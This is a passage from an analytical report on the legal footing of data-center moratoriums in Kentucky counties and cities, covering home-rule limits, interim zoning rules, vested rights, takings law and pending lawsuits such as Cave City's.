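A lawsuit in Simpson County raises a similar question. In December 2025 the county adopted an ordinance that restricts "advanced technology centers" to heavy industrial zones and requires a conditional use permit. WNKY's *Data center developer sues Simpson County over zoning authority* reports that TenKey LandCo, which plans a data center in the city of Franklin, sued, arguing that the county had no authority to regulate development in the city. In May, WNKY's *Judge denies key procedural motions in Simpson County data center lawsuit* reported that the judge had refused to disqualify the county's lawyers or put the case on hold. Neither ruling settled who has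 authority in Franklin.

The answer matters little for the Murray project, which appears to be outside both of Bell County's cities, but it would matter if another developer chose an industrial lot in Middlesboro.

Bell County can't regulate land across the Knox County line, even if the same company owns both parcels and the same power line serves them. If Murray's land crosses the line, he could try to move the buildings into Knox County, and Bell County residents could still hear the fans. Nothing suggests that he plans to do this, and the move might require new engineering studies.

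A developer could likewise build just outside London's limits unless Laurel County had its own restrictions.

### How Burgin could escape Mercer County's ban

A developer can also change which government controls a site without moving the project. Panattoni Data Centers wants to build on farmland that the small city of Burgin may annex from Mercer County, which would double the city's size. In July, the city council voted 3-2 to advance the annexation on first reading, angering the residents in the room (Sonka, 2026, *City council in Mercer County advances annexation*).

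Mercer County's moratorium covers only unincorporated land, and Burgin has no zoning, so no local land-use rule would block Panattoni once the land was in the city. Robin Dean, a Burgin resident, told the council it risked becoming "a pawn in a game of jurisdictional convenience."

The company told the city that the project would bring more than 1,500 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones. Joe Monroe, the interim mayor, told Sonka in August that he was neutral until someone proved the annexation would work. He said Panattoni had filed a new petition but asked him to keep it off that month's agenda. He also said the company would not draw up final plans until after the annexation. That order suits the developer, because the city would give up its best bargaining tool, the annexation vote, before it knew what the company wanted to build.

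Burgin could close the gap by passing its own moratorium or refusing to annex the land. The county might also try an ordinance with penalties that applied in its cities, though it would then face the same objection as Simpson County. The county's effort to write permanent rules has also stalled. Niemeyer (2026) reports in *Mercer County officials reject regulations to allow data centers* that in late September, county officials rejected regulations that would have allowed data centers next to a coal-fired power plant.

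Murray could not easily copy Panattoni's plan. A Kentucky city can annex only land that adjoins its boundary, so Pineville or Middlesboro would first have to extend its boundary to the site, and its council would have to want the annexation.

### Where local governments get the power

Kentucky's cities and counties have "home rule", a general power to pass local laws without asking the legislature for permission each time, and cities have the broader version. A city may do anything that serves a public purpose and does not conflict with the state constitution or a statute, according to FindLaw's *Power for public purpose only*. An action conflicts with a statute if the statute expressly forbids it, or if the legislature has already enacted a "comprehensive scheme" on the same subject.

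The Kentucky Supreme Court enforced this limit in 2016, when it struck down Louisville's minimum wage ordinance for conflicting with state wage law. It did so even though its opinion, available on FindLaw, called local authority "broad."

A developer who sued London would probably argue that the state planning law, Chapter 100 of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, is a comprehensive scheme, so a city that wants to restrict land use must follow its procedures and can't rely on home rule. The chapter has rules for forming planning commissions, preparing plans, and adopting and amending zoning. London could reply that a temporary pause is not zoning because it doesn't assign uses to particular zones. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the pause affects an owner in the same way as removing data centers from every zone for two years.

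The legislature gave counties a list of specific powers instead of general power, and the list does not mention moratoriums. It includes planning and zoning, but only "according to the provisions of KRS Chapter 100". It also includes controlling public nuisances, conserving soil, water and air, and regulating commerce "for the protection and convenience of the public".

If Bell County has no zoning, it would have to defend its ban under those other powers. The conservation power fits some of the residents' complaints, especially those about streams, and the commerce power might cover a new industry. Nuisance is a harder argument, since nobody has built anything yet. A developer would answer that the legislature listed zoning separately and attached conditions to it, and that a county can't avoid those conditions by calling a land-use ban a commercial regulation. This is the most serious legal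 threat to the moratorium because it would apply even if two years were a reasonable length.

A developer might also argue that a ban conflicts with the state's tax breaks for data centers. This argument is less convincing because the tax law makes a project cheaper in any county that accepts it but does not require a county to accept one.

### The 12-month limit on interim rules

Chapter 100 does allow temporary land-use rules, but they become void after 12 months, or sooner if permanent ones replace them. According to FindLaw, a planning commission and the local governments must first have adopted a statement of goals, and the commission must also have adopted at least the land-use part of its plan. The governments may then enact "interim zoning or other kinds of growth management regulations" while the commission finishes the rest of the plan.

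A two-year ban on one kind of building closely resembles the interim growth management regulations that the statute covers. If a court treated the moratoriums as such regulations, Bell County's would end around July 2, 2027, and London's around August 3, 2027, each about a year early. But the statute was meant for places that are starting to plan, and a court might decide that it doesn't apply to data center moratoriums.

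Bell County may not have met the conditions for even a 12-month rule. The Kentucky Association of Counties counted 58 counties with planning in 2025, 40 of which also had zoning. A county with neither would have no land-use plan on which to base interim rules.

London's position is better because it already has a planning commission and permanent zoning, so it can argue that the 12-month limit is for governments that do not yet have them. It could call the moratorium a temporary amendment to its zoning code, but an amendment requires a public hearing before the planning commission and a recommendation to the council. Calling it an interim rule would not avoid the hearing, because interim rules need the same procedure as permanent ones, according to FindLaw's *Bylaws and procedures*. News accounts of the August vote do not mention a commission hearing, though the city may have held one.

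London's safest course would be to hold that hearing now, if it hasn't already, and pass the ordinance again. This would be easy while no developer is waiting. Bell County can't fix its problem as easily, because it may have no planning commission to hold a hearing.

### Rights from work already done

A new land-use rule normally does not apply to a project if the developer already has a "vested right" to build under the old rules. Courts in most states look for a valid permit, followed by substantial construction or spending in good faith. Buying land and planning to build is usually not enough.

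This test is hard to apply in a county without zoning, where a developer might not need a land-use permit. Murray could argue that his clearing was legal when he did it and that he had done everything the county then required. He could also point to the reimbursement agreement with the utility if it requires him to pay for work done on his behalf. Money he spent after July 2 would help his case much less, because he knew about the ban by then.

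The county would answer that clearing land is a small part of a multibillion-dollar project. Murray had no signed tenant at the end of June, and no account of the site describes a foundation or a building. Cleared land also still has some value for other uses. The county has the better argument on the public evidence, but Murray's contracts and bills could change that.

To claim a vested right, Murray would need to show that the clearing before July was for a data center. That would make it difficult to claim that similar clearing in August was for something else.

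Oldham County's 2025 moratorium might have led to a ruling on these rights. When the fiscal court was debating it, an official told WDRB that the county could not tell a developer to "take your application and walk" and had to process the application. The fiscal court applied the moratorium to the pending application anyway, but the developer withdrew before a judge had to decide whether the county could do that.

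### When a temporary ban requires compensation

Even a lawful ban can cost a government money. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a rule depriving land of all economically beneficial use is generally a taking, whatever its purpose.

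Ten years later, in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, the court considered whether this rule applied to moratoriums. A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their property during that time.

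The court disagreed, 6-3. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a court must consider the property's whole life, and that land an owner can't build on for 32 months still has value because the ban will end. He also worried that automatic compensation would push officials to rush their planning or abandon it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, thought a ban of that length was too long to treat as an ordinary planning delay.

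Under the decision, a moratorium can still require compensation. Courts must weigh each one under the factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much the rule costs the owner, how much it interferes with the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it is. Stevens wrote that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", but he did not set a fixed one-year limit, since a lower court had found the 32-month delay at Lake Tahoe reasonable.

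Bell County should be able to defeat a claim for automatic compensation. Its ban is shorter and much narrower than the one at Lake Tahoe, because Murray can still use the land for timber, storage or another industry. He could argue under *Penn Central* that nearly all of the site's value comes from its power connection and that the county imposed the ban with his project in mind. The county could answer that it passed a general rule, that he had no tenant to lose, and that the electricity might still be available in 2028.

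Bell County's weakest point is that it had no publicly known study or draft rules by early December. The Tahoe agency needed 32 months because it was writing a complicated plan. A court might be less patient with a county that spent two years without commissioning a study or drafting a rule. Keeping minutes, hiring an engineer and setting a date for draft rules would help the county in court as well as in planning.

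London currently faces little risk of having to pay compensation, because no owner is known to have lost a project. The risk could grow if the city uses its option to extend the ban to September 30, 2029. The moratorium would then last almost 38 months, longer than the one at Lake Tahoe, and London would find it harder to explain why a city that already had a zoning code needed that much time.

A large legal claim can matter even if it is weak. In Hill County, Texas, the developer RCM Hill sued in federal court on May 27 over a data center moratorium. It had contracts to buy more than 800 acres and argued that the county had exceeded its powers. The law firm K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) put the takings-based claim at $100 million. The county rescinded the moratorium about a week after the suit (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

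Hill County gave in before a judge ruled on the claim, so the case does not show that the developer would have won. Texas counties also typically lack the power to block development, while Kentucky counties can adopt zoning. But a $100 million claim would come to about $4,400 per Bell County resident, and officials there might also decide they could not afford the risk.

A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the company was inconsistent about which property interest it claimed to have lost, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company may try again. Murray would also need to be clear about which property interest is at stake, since the law does not equally protect owning land, having a contract with a utility and expecting a tenant.

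### The Cave City lawsuit

The closest Kentucky test is a lawsuit in Cave City, near Mammoth Cave. Kentucky Industrial Alliance owns about 604 acres there and had given a data center developer an option to buy land. The company sued on June 8, less than three weeks after the city passed its one-year moratorium.

The date of the company's application is central to the case. On April 30, the planning commission approved draft rules that would have allowed data centers in heavy industrial zones. The rules would have required each site to be able to produce at least half of its own electricity and its buildings to be at least 1,000 feet from residential zones. On May 11, the day the council was due to consider those rules, the company applied to develop 381 acres. That evening the council rejected the rules and voted 4-1 for a moratorium instead. It held the two official readings on May 18 and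 May 20.

Kentucky Industrial Alliance's *Verified Complaint and Petition for Declaratory Judgment* (2026) makes four main arguments:

- The moratorium is an amendment to the zoning text, so the council had to refer it to the planning commission, which had to give notice and hold a hearing. The council did neither.
- The ban is arbitrary. The council made no clear findings about why it was necessary, did not connect the length to any work on new rules, and had just turned down rules that were ready.
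- The council denied the company due process by rushing the ordinance through in nine days.
- The company has a vested right to a decision under the old rules. It spent $2 million on an additional 75.8 acres to secure the option agreement, and $2,655 on filing fees.

The company wants the court to declare the moratorium invalid or, failing that, to order the commission to consider its plan under the earlier rules.

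Cave City's main defense is that there was no plan to consider. Its lawyers argue that the company filed only a two-page form, without engineering drawings or the other required documents, according to Glasgow News 1's *Cave City moves to toss lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). They say the company therefore suffered no legal injury, and that buying land, signing an option and paying fees did not give it vested rights. The planning commission agrees that the application it received did not include a plan, and says it did not have to hold a hearing on a plan.

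The defense seems strong on vested rights, since a two-page form falls far short of a permit or a building. It is less persuasive on injury, because the company owns the land and the moratorium now prevents it from filing a complete plan. The company's best claim seems to be the one about the missing hearing, because it depends on the steps the council took rather than how far the project had gone.

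London would face the same claim if its council skipped the planning commission. It could more easily rebut the charge of arbitrariness, because it had no finished data center rules to reject and said it was acting because it needed to study the issue, but its ban is twice as long. If Bell County has no zoning to amend, the lack of a planning hearing might not matter, but the county would then have to explain where it got the power to ban a land use.

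### A cemetery and a delay

On June 30, Kentucky Industrial Alliance filed a second suit, asking the court to void all of Cave City's 2024 annexation of about 245 acres of the site. The claim depends on who owned a cemetery of less than a tenth of an acre. The city used a procedure that requires written consent from every owner, and the company says the family business that signed did not own the cemetery (Wilson, 2026, *Second lawsuit seeks to void Cave City annexation*).

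Kentucky Industrial Alliance wants to take its land out of a city to escape the city's moratorium, while Panattoni wants its land to become part of a city to escape a county's.

On August 24, the two sides agreed to combine the suits and argue about the annexation first. Brandon Murley, a lawyer for the company, said a ruling that the city had no jurisdiction over the land would resolve the moratorium dispute too. Judge John T. Alexander accepted the plan. He said the case was "not a referendum" on data centers and that his job was to decide whether officials had followed the law (Brown, 2026, *Industrial Alliance lawsuits against Cave City consolidated*).

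That agreement is the latest known significant step. The court had scheduled a hearing for July 20 on a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the ban during the case, but the company was still asking for the injunction in late August. The next court date was November 23, and Alexander had said he would not hold a major hearing then. By early December, there was no public sign of a ruling on the annexation or the moratorium.

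Other local governments may learn little from the case. If the company wins on the cemetery issue, the judge may never decide whether a Kentucky city can impose a moratorium. Even if he does, a trial court's ruling would not bind judges in Bell or Laurel County, although lawyers there would certainly cite it. An appeals court's decision would carry much more weight, but Cave City's moratorium is due to end in May 2027, probably before an appeals court could rule.

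### Officials who doubt that moratoriums are legal

Some Kentucky officials were cautious about moratoriums from the start. Chris Elleman, Garrard County's judge-executive, thought a county without planning and zoning could not impose one. Murray's mayor, Bob Rogers, had said his city would not consider one for fear of legal repercussions. In June, the city council passed a one-week moratorium anyway, according to WKMS's *Murray City Council approves moratorium on data center applications for one week*. Rogers said it was meant to shorten the time developers had to apply before the new zoning rules were ready.

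Murray's approach is much easier to defend than a two-year ban because the city already had a draft ordinance under review by its planning commission and a date for the next vote. It also had no applications, so the pause harmed almost no one. But few governments are that close to finishing their rules.

Doug Gorman, Warren County's judge-executive, told the WKU Herald that many places were using moratoriums because they had no comprehensive planning and zoning. He and Elleman describe the same difficulty. Counties without planning and zoning most need a moratorium, because they have no other way to stop a project, but they may have the least legal authority to impose one.

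The Kentucky League of Cities, which represents city governments, disputes that moratoriums are unlawful. It argues that cities need the discretion to pause "unforeseen land use proposals" while they write rules to protect public health and safety. It is also helping to pay for Cave City's defense. Randy Strobo, a Louisville environmental lawyer, told Niemeyer that the pauses give local governments time to "catch up" with a huge new land use.

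These are good reasons for the legislature to authorize moratoriums, and a court would consider them when judging whether a pause was reasonable. They do not establish that Kentucky law already permits a two-year pause. The league's argument is also about cities, so it supports London's moratorium more than that of Bell County, which has narrower powers and may lack a planning commission. The legislature could settle the matter in 2027 by stating how long a local government may pause data centers and what it must do during the pause.

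There was no public sign of a lawsuit over either ban by early December 2026. No one in London has an obvious reason to sue. In Bell County, Murray does, but a suit would be expensive, would let the county's lawyers question his dealings with the tenant and the utility, and might not end before July 2028. Cave City's case had gone six months without a known ruling on its moratorium. A developer in a hurry may do better to negotiate with the fiscal court or build elsewhere, so a ban with doubtful legal authority could still last its full two years.
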